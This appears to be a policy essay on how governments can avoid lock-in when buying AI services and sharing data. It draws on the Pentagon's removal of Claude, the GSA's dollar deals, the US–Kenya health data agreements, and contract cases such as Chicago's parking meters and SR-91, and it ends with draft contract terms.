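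Many users resisted. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to automate their work, and the technology chief of one federal agency planned to delay too, expecting the two sides to settle before the deadline. One official described staff going back to Microsoft Excel for tasks Claude used to do. Most of these people preferred Claude, so they had reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But their accounts also show that an exit can fail if staff expect leaders to reverse the decision and so have little reason to start the work.

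Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. In late October, about seven weeks after the phase-out was due to end, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. The reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they don't show how much of the work remained in October.

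The Pentagon had already adopted a policy that might have helped. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that defence contractors must keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme, partly to prevent lock-in. Four months later, the Pentagon itself still relied on a single language model on classified networks.

A second supplier could be cheap for the invented ministry. Suppose the ministry sends 5% of its documents to a rival, and keeping that rival approved and connected costs an extra 3 million a year. Without a rival, an order to remove the main supplier would leave the ministry without a service for nine months, during which 15 million documents would arrive. Having staff summarise them by hand would cost 15 each instead of 5, or an extra 150 million in total. The second supplier is therefore worth having if the chance of a forced exit is more than 2% a year. The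 rival would also need enough spare capacity to take over all the work quickly, so the contract should reserve that capacity.

### AI for a dollar

Staff habits also matter when a contract expires. Through its OneGov programme, the US General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, negotiated access to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for between $0.47 and $1 per agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under these deals, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

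The three deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A month before that, GSA had not announced a plan for what would follow. Google's terms required agencies to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and their price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's terms gave only the date when access would end. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the government's chief information officer, told FedScoop that he did not expect the renewal price to be a dollar. He expected suppliers to base it openly on agencies' use and the cost of serving them.

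At an illustrative price of $10 per person a month, access for all 3.4 million people would cost $408 million a year. Many of them may never use the tools, so an agency should count its active users before it renews.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies had most of their bargaining power before the discounts ended. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Her concern is that habit, more than technology, will keep agencies from switching. An agency can change chatbots without moving a database, but its staff have saved projects and learned what works, and most will stay with the tool they know to avoid starting again. If an agency takes the tool away, some staff may use AI tools it has not approved. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals reported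 using unapproved AI tools.

GSA argues that a single large buyer gets better terms than dozens of agencies negotiating separately, and it puts OneGov's total savings at $1.6 billion. That figure covers other technology as well as AI, and it came out before any agency had paid a renewal price for the three AI tools. Competition among the three suppliers should also limit what each can charge, especially in agencies whose staff have used more than one. FedScoop reported how poorly prepared agencies were for the renewals, but not what they went on to pay.

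### Why suppliers offer low entry prices

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a 2007 survey of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain that suppliers will accept a loss to win a customer who will later find it expensive to leave. The customer gets a bargain at first and pays too much afterwards.

Suppose any supplier can provide the ministry's service for 100 million a year, including a normal profit, and changing supplier costs 40 million. The contract lasts one year, with one renewal. At renewal, a rival would charge 100 million and the ministry would also have to pay the switching cost, so the existing supplier can charge just under 140 million. Suppliers know this when they first bid, so they compete for the extra 40 million by cutting the first-year price to 60 million.

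| Case | First year | Renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Switching cost of 40, with strong competition at the start | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Switching cost expected to be 40 but grows to 70 | 60 | 170 | 230 |
| Switching cost of 40, with weak competition at the start | 100 | 140 | 240 |

*All figures in millions, ignoring interest.*

In the second case the ministry pays the same total as it would with no switching cost, so a low entry price does not necessarily leave it worse off. The ministry loses when its dependence grows more than the bidders expected, or when too few suppliers compete for the first contract. Farrell and Klemperer concluded that competing to lock in a customer can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but more often weakens competition and strengthens existing suppliers.

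Government officials who accept a low first-year price can report a saving and leave the higher price that follows to a later budget. A very low price also encourages an agency to adopt a tool widely before anyone has tested whether it is worth its normal price.

A supplier that offers a price near zero would have to recover almost the whole cost later. It may expect high switching costs or many years of renewals. It may also want the government as a prominent customer, or hope that civil servants will use the same tool elsewhere. The ministry cannot tell which of these is true, but it can ask for a maximum renewal price before it accepts the discount. If the supplier refuses, the ministry should assume that the supplier plans to recover the money at renewal. The contract should also let the ministry pay the market price at renewal if that is lower than the maximum.

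Staying with a supplier can be cheaper than leaving, even when the supplier charges far more than its rivals. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. Staying may have been the right decision by then, but the department could have done more about the cost years earlier, when it could still choose how much to depend on one company's products.

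### What the ministry must be able to take with it

A right to export data does not cover everything that makes an AI service useful. The ministry should list what a new supplier would need and write a term for each item:

| Item | Why it may not transfer | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | The supplier stores them in its own format | The supplier exports them in a named open format within 30 days of a request |
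| Instructions and automated workflows | Staff wrote them for one model's habits | The ministry owns them and receives a plain-text copy every three months |
| Test documents and marks | The supplier's system holds the only copy | The ministry or its independent tester keeps the master copy |
| Search index | Each model turns text into numbers in its own way, which other models cannot read | The ministry keeps the original text and budgets for a new index |
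| A model adapted to the ministry's work | The supplier owns the underlying model | The ministry owns the training examples and can use them with another supplier |
| Records of past outputs | Courts and auditors may ask for them years later | The supplier hands over a complete copy before it deletes its own |

Bright and colleagues go further, recommending that a government receive unlimited rights to any model trained on its data, including the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A government can reasonably insist on this when it pays a company to build a model from scratch or to adapt an open-weight one. A company that sells the same closed model to thousands of customers is unlikely to agree, so for most AI services the ministry should secure the training examples instead.

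Another recommendation is to put software between the ministry's applications and the model, so that engineers can change the model without rewriting every application. This makes the first replacement faster, but the ministry still has to rewrite its instructions to the model, since wording that works well with one model may work badly with the next.

The contract should also fix the price of the old supplier's help during the transition. A ministry that waits until it has announced its departure will be negotiating with a company that has nothing more to gain from pleasing it. For example, the supplier could agree to continue the service for up to 12 months at the existing price per document, and to provide engineers for migration at a set daily rate. It will charge for this promise, since it must keep staff and computing available for a departing customer. The supplier's duty to help should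 apply whichever side ends the contract and for whatever reason, including a government order like the Pentagon's.

To test whether the terms work, the ministry could ask the supplier once a year to export everything needed for 1% of the documents. A rival would then try to run the service from those files alone. The ministry would discover anything missing while the supplier still wanted the contract renewed.

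### Current rules on portability

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. When a contract ends, officials should make sure that the government keeps access to its data and anything derived from it. The memorandum applies to tenders issued and options exercised from about the start of October 2025, a few weeks after GSA announced the dollar deals. It does not cover national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon on its classified networks.

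GSA proposed a more specific clause in March 2026 for AI sold through its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The draft would give the government ownership of its data and of custom work that suppliers develop for it, and would stop suppliers from using that data to train their models for other customers. Ownership would prevent a supplier from withholding the custom work, but an agency would still need terms covering export formats, continued service and the price of migration. An agency cannot rely on any of these terms until they are in its own signed contract.

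The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. The provider cannot require more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the switching period once, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for switching.

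The Act leaves some costs in place. A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and the ban on switching charges does not apply to services built mainly for one customer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules further for services adapted to a customer's needs under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. A ministry with an older contract should check whether that change has become law before relying on the Act.

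These rights would help the ministry in the last five months of a 20-month open tender, when it moves its records and runs the old and new systems side by side. The ministry spends the first 15 months writing the requirements, running the competition and approving the new system, and only it can shorten that work.

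## Limiting what a data agreement gives away

An agreement to share data can be harder to undo than the ministry's document service, where ending the contract stops both the payments and the supplier's work. After a data agreement ends, the partner receives no new records but may still hold copies of the old ones and models it has trained on them, so the ministry has to set limits before it sends anything.

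### Why ending the agreement does not bring the data back

Training a model on public records changes the model's weights, and deleting the records afterwards does not undo the change. Even a two-year licence can therefore have permanent effects.

Better AI can also raise the value of the data after the ministry has set the price. If the ministry sells permanent rights to its old case files for 20 million, and better models make the files worth 100 million three years later, the developer keeps the gain. If the ministry instead sells training rights for two years at a time, it can charge more when the developer renews. The developer can keep using the models it has already trained, but these will soon be outdated, and it needs a new licence to train their successors on the files. The files could also lose value if developers find substitutes, in which case a permanent sale would have brought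 in more money.

The risk to the people in the records can also grow. There are about 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date over an 80-year span. In a town of 10,000 people with evenly spread ages, about 84% of residents share their combination with nobody else. Anyone with a marketing list that includes birth dates could put most of the names back on "anonymous" medical records.

AI lowers the cost of difficult matches that can identify people in anonymised records, such as linking a doctor's notes to social media posts. If a match costs 10 per record today and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for a given AI capability, matching a million records would cost 10 million now and about 59,000 in two years. The ministry cannot improve the anonymisation of a copy it has already handed over.

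Aggregated data, which gives totals for groups instead of individual records, is safer but can still expose people. If one table shows that 41 of a clinic's patients have HIV, and another shows 40 after leaving out the clinic's staff, anyone with both tables can tell that one staff member has HIV.

### What the United States asked for and what Kenya signed

The US health agreements of 2025 and 2026 can include three documents. A main agreement covers funding, usually for five years. A data-sharing agreement covers information from health record systems. A specimen-sharing agreement covers samples of viruses and other pathogens, along with their genetic sequences and related data.

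Press reports often merge the last two. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) describes commitments to provide up to 25 years of patient data, but the 25-year period in the US template applies to specimens and the data attached to them. The table compares that template, the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), with the data agreement Kenya signed, as described in People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025).

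| | US specimen template (draft) | Kenya's data agreement (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| What Kenya or another country provides | Samples, sequences and related data, starting within five days of a request | Mainly totals from health record systems, with as few individual records as practical |
| Length | 25 years, in brackets | Seven years |
| Permitted use | Public health, including the development of tests, vaccines and treatments | Activities listed in the funding agreement |
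| Other users | Up to ten US organisations outside government | Users on a list the two governments agree |
| Benefits | A place in the queue behind US needs, for products made primarily from the country's samples | Left to separate agreements |
| Data already shared | The US can keep using it after the country leaves | The US must dispose of it under Kenyan rules and US records standards |

Under the template, either side can leave before the 25 years are up, with a year's notice, once the funding agreement is no longer in effect. If the funding ended in 2030, a country could stop sending specimens by the end of 2031. But the United States would keep its permanent right to use anything the country had already sent, and that right matters more than the 25-year term.

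At least eleven countries had signed specimen agreements by July 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). The advocacy group compared seven signed texts with the template and found that they kept most of the template's wording. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda won the right to know when the United States passes on their samples, but their agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients. Kenya and Tanzania say they signed no specimen agreement. Ouma Oluga, a Kenyan health official, told Devex that the Americans had really wanted one and Kenya had refused.

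Most of the discussion of AI comes from commentators rather than the documents, and the specimen template does not mention it. Shirley Genga, who researches AI and human rights, found that Kenya's data agreement does not address AI's ability to identify people in anonymised data (JURIST, 2026). African Business links the deals to America's search for data to train AI models but cites no supporting clause.

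Legal commentators disagree about whether Kenya's terms would allow the United States to train AI on shared data. Munga and Mosero (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the agreements neither authorise nor clearly prohibit using pathogen data for purposes beyond health cooperation, which could include training AI. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, point out that the data agreement limits American use to the purposes of the funding agreement, but they doubt that Kenya could detect a breach, because those purposes include activities as broad as surveillance and analytics. A purpose clause protects the ministry only if it is narrow enough for an auditor to recognise a forbidden use.

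### The Kenyan court cases

The Kenyan and US governments both said the deal was safe because the United States would receive only aggregated data. Susan Burns, who heads the US embassy in Nairobi, said the deal only formalised years of existing policy, according to Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*. Kenya's government also argued that blocking the deal threatened health programmes serving about 1.4 million people.

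Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya sued in December 2025, objecting that the government had not consulted the public and that the deal put private medical data at risk. The federation also argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall, restrict or oversee the data once it was abroad (Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026)). The High Court suspended the data sharing on 11 December and the whole framework on 19 December.

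The Court of Appeal lifted the second order in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The judges held that interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria could cost lives, which would also be irreversible (allAfrica, 2026). Because the framework covered both treatment and data sharing, suspending all of it put patients at risk. The first order had avoided this by suspending only the data sharing. If a government puts the two in separate agreements, a court can more easily suspend data sharing without interrupting treatment.

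On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the funding framework and the data agreement void. She found that the government had breached the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability, according to KELIN (2026), a Kenyan health-rights group that Maleche directs. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that she also refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days for diplomatic and legislative consultations. On KELIN's account, she based the ruling on how the government made the agreements, so a court might uphold similar data terms after proper consultation.

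The ruling cancelled the agreement that required the United States to keep Kenya's data confidential and dispose of it, so any data already sent may now have less protection. It is unclear whether Kenya sent any between May and December, because the Court of Appeal's decision concerned the 19 December order and the earlier order on data may have remained in force. A ministry can guard against losing this protection by putting the confidentiality and disposal duties in a separate undertaking that remains binding if a court voids the main agreement.

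### Why other governments objected

The United States wants samples and data to protect itself against pandemics, especially since it left the World Health Organization (WHO) and lost access to what countries share there. Zimbabwe's government withdrew from talks because it saw too little in return. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said Zimbabwe would have had to provide biological resources and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments, and that the United States had not offered its own disease data.

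Munga and Mosero report that Zambian negotiators questioned sharing data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid. The template's exit clause partly addresses that objection, but it does not return data the country has already sent. Zambia signed a main agreement on 8 October 2026, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*. African Business lists Ghana and South Africa among the countries that rejected the deal or paused talks over concerns about privacy and sovereignty. Senegal signed, but the announcement said that its agreement gave the United States no access to private patient data and that Senegalese law still governed data protection.

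### Terms for the ministry's own data

If an AI developer asks for the ministry's archive of case files, the ministry could use these terms:

| Term | What the ministry could require | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A short list of permitted uses, with written consent for any other | Words such as "research" can cover almost anything |
| Access | The developer's software runs on the ministry's computers, and only approved results leave | Results can contain personal details |
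| Length | Two or three years of access | The developer keeps what it has learned |
| Training | A separate licence for each model | The developer may describe training as "product improvement" |
| After termination | Confidentiality and audit duties last as long as the developer holds any copy or model | The ministry needs a court that the developer will obey |
| Deletion | Deletion of all copies within 30 days, including those held by subcontractors, and of any model trained without permission | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
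| Benefits | A fixed payment or a guaranteed right to use the product | The product may never appear |
| Review | A new decision before each new use, and a yearly test of whether people can be identified | It cannot reach copies outside the ministry's control |

Letting a supplier use data without copying it does the most to make the other terms enforceable. OpenSAFELY, a system that University of Oxford researchers built in 2020, does this with English medical records. Researchers write their programs using invented records, and the system runs them on the real ones. Staff check the results before releasing them. The system also keeps a public log of every program, so outsiders can see what each researcher did.

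AI training is harder to control this way because the result is a model, which can memorise parts of its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this by extracting names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2. The ministry could keep the trained model on its own computers, or test it for memorised records before letting it leave.

It also matters whether data is made anonymous before or after it is sent. KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), an advisory from a group of Kenyan organisations, notes that it was unclear whether Kenya would aggregate its data before sending it or the United States would do so afterwards. A recipient that does the aggregating receives the individual records first.

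To check for deletion, the ministry can plant records of a few invented people in each developer's copy. If one of them later appears in a model's answers or in another company's files, the ministry knows which copy leaked or survived. Finding none does not prove that the developer deleted everything, so the penalty has to account for undetected misuse. If a developer could gain 10 million by keeping a copy and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is above 50 million.

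Courts and regulators can enforce deletion against companies. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the identity company Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models as well as photos. Enforcing deletion against a foreign government is harder. The US specimen template preserves each side's immunity from lawsuits and leaves disputes to consultation between the two governments.

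The word "primarily" weakens the template's promise of benefits. A vaccine may combine fragments from several countries' samples, so no country could show that its samples were the main source. African countries have proposed at the WHO that manufacturers set aside 20% of production in an emergency, half as donations and half at cost, whichever country supplied the samples. The ministry could likewise ask for a fixed payment or a guaranteed service, so that it would not have to prove how much its files contributed to a product.

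### Moorfields and DeepMind

In 2016 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, part of the National Health Service, agreed to give Google's AI company DeepMind about a million anonymised eye scans for research. DeepMind cleaned and labelled the scans, and Moorfields kept ownership of the improved collection. If the research led to an approved product, the hospital could use it free at all its UK sites for an initial five years.

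Two years later the partners reported in Nature Medicine that their system recommended the right referral in 94% of cases, matching leading specialists. The system does not appear to have reached routine use, so the promised free access has been worth little so far. The cleaned scans were useful straight away, and by 2018 hospital researchers were using them in nine other studies. This suggests a public body should ask for something it can use even if no product follows.

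DeepMind's work with another London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had a worse start. In 2015 the trust gave the company identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The UK's data regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not adequately informed patients.

### Whether short terms deter investment

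A developer may argue that it cannot afford to clean and organise public data without a long agreement. If the developer loses access to the data when the agreement ends, the cleaning is a specific investment, so the argument has the same logic as the case for a long lease on a building. Whether a long agreement is justified again depends on how quickly the developer recovers its money.

Suppose the developer spends 30 million cleaning the archive and wants an 8% return. If the data earns 12 million a year, the developer recovers its money and that return within three years. At 5 million a year, it needs almost nine years. The developer would need 25 years only if it expected to earn 2.8 million a year, and a ministry should then ask why anyone would pay 30 million for the work.

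The ministry can also shorten the term by sharing the cost. If the developer earns 5 million a year, a three-year term would repay about 13 million of its spending. The ministry could pay the other 17 million and keep the cleaned data, which it could offer to other developers or use itself.

The health agreements give little support to the argument that a long term is needed to recover an investment in cleaning and organising data. The United States promised $175 million for Kenya's data systems under a seven-year term, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. That money was part of an aid programme, so it doesn't show what a commercial developer would accept. The 25-year specimen template contains no American commitment to clean or organise anything, so the need to recover such an investment cannot explain its length.

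## Keeping the power to change laws and rules of use

The Kenyan court voided the health agreements because of how the government made them. A government that follows every procedure can still sign a contract that makes later decisions expensive. If the ministry promises its suppliers that the law will stay the same, or that the state will compensate them when it changes, a later parliament has to count that cost when it considers an AI safety rule.

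### Promises about future law

A stabilisation clause protects an investor from changes in the law. The strictest form, a freezing clause, exempts the project from any law passed after signing. An economic equilibrium clause lets new laws apply but obliges the government to restore the investor's expected profit. The agreements for the oil pipeline from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey contained such a clause. After criticism from Amnesty International, the companies committed in 2003 not to use it against certain laws on human rights, health, safety and the environment.

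Change-in-law clauses, which are common in public-private partnerships, divide the cost of complying with new laws between the public body and the contractor. Under the British Treasury's standard Private Finance Initiative contract, the public body paid the cost of laws that singled out the contractor or its type of service, such as a new rule for private prisons. The contractor paid the running costs of general laws, such as a higher minimum wage, and the two sides shared the cost of any building work that general laws required.

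Suppliers argue that without such protection they will charge for political risk or not bid. The firm building the ministry's site would price this risk the same way it prices the risk that the ministry leaves without paying. If it sees a 2% chance each year that a new law will make the site worthless, it needs 23.8 million a year in rent instead of 20.4 million. If the government promises full compensation, the rent stays at 20.4 million and taxpayers bear the risk.

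The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation if the state takes their land will build too much on land the state may need. Similarly, an AI supplier that is promised full compensation for changes in the law has little reason to avoid designs that a foreseeable safety law would forbid.

### Chicago's parking meters

In December 2008 Chicago leased its 36,000 parking meters to the company Chicago Parking Meters for 75 years in return for $1.157 billion, which the city needed to fill a budget gap. The council approved the lease 40 to 5, two days after the mayor's administration announced the terms (Chicago Office of Inspector General, *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters*, 2009).

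The inspector general estimated that the meters would have been worth $2.13 billion to the city if it had kept them and raised prices as the lease allowed, $974 million more than it received. *Chicago Metered Parking System Transaction Summary and Valuation Analysis* (2009), by the city's financial adviser, William Blair, argued that the inspector general had ignored some running costs and used too low a discount rate, 7.06% instead of 10.4%. A payment of $1 million in 30 years is worth $129,000 today at the lower rate and $51,000 at the higher one. With these changes, William Blair valued the meters at between $848 million and $1.295 billion.

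William Blair was defending a deal it had worked on, but the inspector general's figure is also uncertain. The Reason Foundation noted that its underlying scenarios ranged from $1.16 billion to $4.25 billion. Later events favour the inspector general. By 2022 the company had recovered its investment and $502.5 million more, with 61 years left in the deal, according to an audit cited in the office's *Advisory on the City’s Monitoring of Concessionaire Agreements* (2024).

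The valuation left out the lease's effect on street policy. The city kept the right to set prices and hours and to add or remove meters, as the inspector general's *Description of City’s Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession* (2012) explains. The company bears the loss if people drive less, which the city's finance chief, Saffold (2009), stressed when defending the deal. But if the city's own decisions reduce meter income, the city must compensate the company through "true-up" payments.

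These payments rose from less than $6,000 in 2009 to $14 million in 2011 and $20 million in 2018, according to Peltin's *Parking Meters*. One councillor who wanted to return 270 meters in his ward to their old hours learned that it would cost $608,753 over three years. A bus lane, a cycle lane or a café terrace costs extra if it replaces metered spaces. In 2016 the city installed 752 new meters to offset the payments. The city also agreed not to operate most kinds of new public car park within a mile of the company's spaces until 2083.

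In March 2020 the mayor responded to the pandemic by limiting parking tickets to safety violations for two and a half months. The company demanded $322 million in compensation for this and for later changes to the number of spaces, and the city's lawyers recommended settling for $15.5 million, according to Cherone's *Pay $15.5M to Parking Meter Firm to Resolve Claim*.

Chicago recovered a little bargaining power in 2026 because the lease required the council's consent to any sale. The city bid $3.2 billion to buy the meters back, then withdrew because it would have had to borrow billions. In September the council let the investment firm Stonepeak buy the company for $2.53 billion. WTTW News' *Chicago’s Parking Meters Have Been Sold, Again. Here’s What to Know* (2026) reports that Stonepeak will pay the city $75 million and 5% of its profits, which the city expects to total $376 million over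 57 years. The right to refuse had limits, and Kwon's *Chicago parking meter vote expected Friday* (2026) reports that officials warned that missing the approval deadline could expose the city to millions in arbitration costs.

### Toll lanes on California's SR-91

Chicago's lease let the city make changes if it paid for them, but California's contract for toll lanes on State Route 91 (SR-91) banned the state outright from building competing transport nearby. In 1990 the state transport department, Caltrans, gave a private company a 35-year franchise to build ten miles of toll lanes down the middle of a congested motorway. The ban covered an "Absolute Protection Zone" extending a mile and a half on either side of the toll road, according to the California State Assembly's *Public/Private Partnerships*.

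The company had a good reason to ask for this, since it was about to spend $126 million on lanes beside free ones. The Los Angeles Times (2000) noted that nearly all toll-road bonds rely on some protection of this kind, because a government could otherwise build enough free lanes to take most of the customers. The public also gained at first. *The Private Sector's Role in Highway Finance* (Boarnet and Dimento, 2004) cites a study of an 18-mile stretch where the afternoon journey fell from 70 minutes to just under 30 after the toll lanes opened.

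As traffic grew, Caltrans found that part of the free road had an accident rate up to 72% higher than comparable motorways. It planned to add merging lanes for $30.6 million under a safety exception in the contract. The company sued for $100 million. Its traffic consultant predicted that the new lanes would cut toll revenue by 40 to 50% a year until 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Road Owner Sues to Block New 91 Lanes*.

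Caltrans dropped the plan. In the settlement, it said it still believed the lanes might make the road safer but could not show that they "clearly qualified under the safety exception", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contract Bars Work on Riverside Freeway*. The company's lawyer said there was no safety problem. The state could not use the exception because the contract put the burden of proof on it and the accident data was in dispute.

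In January 2003 the county's transport authority bought the franchise for $207.5 million, made up of $72.5 million in cash and the company's $135 million of bonds. Caltrans later added a lane in each direction, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *SR-91 Express Lanes, Orange County, CA*. The authority had to buy the whole franchise to change one clause, though the price overstates the cost of removing the ban because the authority also acquired the toll income.

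Boarnet and Dimento conclude that strict non-compete clauses are too inflexible to last for decades, and that a contract should include terms for undoing it. Letting the public body build competing projects if it compensates the contractor would be less rigid. But the U.S. Department of Transportation (2009) warned that compensation clauses can also keep a public body from responding to changing demand, and Chicago's experience supports that warning.

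AI suppliers could ask for similar promises. A ministry that agreed to send all its documents to one supplier could not give a rival 5% of the work to keep it ready. A developer might want a promise that the government will not finance another computing centre nearby for twenty years. A guaranteed minimum payment can protect a supplier's investment without forbidding alternatives. If a supplier insists on exclusivity, the promise should end when the supplier has recovered its investment and should exempt work done for safety or by the state's own staff.

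### United States v. Winstar

During the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, hundreds of lenders known as thrifts failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits ran out of money. Regulators encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let buyers count "supervisory goodwill" towards their required reserves. This was the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of the failed thrift's identifiable assets. In 1989 Congress banned this accounting. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts that later sued, and the third survived by raising private money.

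In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The government had relied on the unmistakability doctrine, under which a state gives up a sovereign power, such as the power to legislate, only if the contract says so in unmistakable terms. The seven agreed on the result but not on how the doctrine applied.

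Four justices thought that the doctrine did not apply, because the thrifts were asking for money, not an exemption from the new law. On this view, a promise to pay if the law changes works like insurance and leaves Congress free to legislate. Three others, led by Antonin Scalia, replied that almost any contract is a promise to pay if one side fails to perform. They applied the doctrine but found that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it. A ministry drafting under American law should therefore state explicitly that the legislature keeps its power to change the law and that the contract allocates the cost of such changes.

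The government also argued that it was not liable for a "public and general" act, one that applies to everyone. Three justices answered that the new law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own bad bargains. In a later savings-and-loan case, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears federal contract disputes, held that the government had breached its duty of good faith by passing a law that removed benefits it had promised.

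After the government was found liable, courts still had to decide how much it owed. By July 2001, five years after the ruling, they had concluded only 15 of about 120 similar cases, in which the claims totalled $20 billion to $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001) describes how an appeals court set aside a $909 million award to one thrift. A contract that fixes the compensation formula in advance would avoid much of this uncertainty. An American agency needs legal authority to promise this compensation, and it must cap the amount because the Antideficiency Act bars open-ended commitments.

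### The English rule

English law reaches a similar position through the rule that a public body cannot fetter its discretion. This means it cannot promise in a contract never to use a power the law gave it for the public good. During the First World War, the British government promised a Swedish shipowner that a ship would be free to leave port, then refused to let it go. In the *Amphitrite* case of 1921, the court held that the government could not contract away its freedom of action in matters concerning the welfare of the state, and the owner received nothing.

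Later cases narrowed the rule for commercial deals. In 1935 Wolverhampton's council gave the aircraft manufacturer Boulton Paul the right to use the town's airfield for up to 99 years. When the council wanted the land for housing, a judge held in 1971 that the grant was valid because the council had used its powers properly in making it. But he refused to order the council to keep the airfield open, because money could compensate the company. Parliament has more power than a council because it can always pass a new law, including one that removes the right to compensation, though this would do some harm to the state's reputation with future suppliers.

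### When a new AI law stops the service

If parliament requires a licence for every AI model above a set level of capability, or pauses the use of such models for a year, the ministry's document service may suddenly become unlawful. If the contract has no clause covering such a change, lawyers will have to argue about whether the ministry still owes the minimum payment and whether the supplier must provide a replacement.

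The supplier can often limit the loss by switching to an older model that the law still allows. The contract should therefore require the supplier to offer a lawful substitute at no higher price, and let the ministry refuse one that fails the caseworkers' test.

A partial ban can also cost the ministry money. If a law stops it from using AI summaries in benefit decisions, which account for 6 million of its 20 million documents a year, 14 million remain. With a minimum purchase of 18 million documents at 5 each, the ministry would pay 20 million a year for documents it could not lawfully send. The minimum should fall by the number of documents the law removes.

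The site is harder to deal with, because a general law can reduce its value to every tenant. If the ministry simply leaves after five years, the firm has 174 million to recover but can expect rent worth 103 million from another tenant. If a pause also drives away other tenants, the firm could lose the full 174 million.

### Who can change the permitted uses

AI suppliers usually publish a policy that forbids some uses of their models. If a contract refers to whichever version of that policy is current, the supplier can change the ministry's rights without asking. Attaching a dated copy to the contract is safer.

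The ministry may prefer a term that allows any lawful use, since its rights then change automatically with the law. Suppliers object that the law may not yet cover a dangerous use, and that they know more about where their models fail. Officials answer that an elected government should not need a company's permission to do something legal. The Pentagon removed Claude after a dispute of this kind. Contract limits disappear when the ministry changes supplier, so a limit that should last, such as one on surveillance, belongs in legislation.

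For the document service, the ministry and the supplier could list the permitted uses and agree how to change the list. If the ministry later wants the system to rank benefit claimants by suspicion of fraud, it makes a written request, and the supplier has 30 days to agree, refuse or propose conditions. Refusing is not a breach, but the ministry can then buy a system for that use elsewhere. The supplier can withdraw an existing use only after giving the ministry enough notice to find a replacement, unless continuing would break the law or create an immediate danger of serious harm. If an independent reviewer later finds there was no such danger, the supplier pays the ministry's extra costs.

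### A draft clause

The ministry could use the following wording in both the service and site contracts:

1. Nothing in this contract limits the power of parliament, the courts or a regulator to change the law. Both sides obey a new law from the day it takes effect.
2. A law is general if it applies to every firm that meets its criteria, whoever the customer is.
3. A measure is aimed at the supplier if it names the supplier or this contract, or if its criteria single out the supplier without a reasonable connection to the measure's purpose.
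4. A measure that responds to the supplier's own breach, or to its failure of a safety test that applies to all similar firms, is not aimed at the supplier.
5. If the two sides disagree, an independent expert decides within 60 days. The measure applies in the meantime.
6. Compensation follows the table below and does not include lost future profit.

| Change | Service contract | Site contract |
|---|---|---|
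| A general law makes the work more expensive | The supplier pays | The firm pays higher running costs, and the two sides share the cost of building work equally |
| A general law stops the work | The ministry stops paying, and either side can leave after 90 days | The ministry pays half the firm's loss |
| A new rule applies only to the government's own use of AI | The ministry pays the extra cost, up to a cap | The ministry pays the extra cost, up to a cap |
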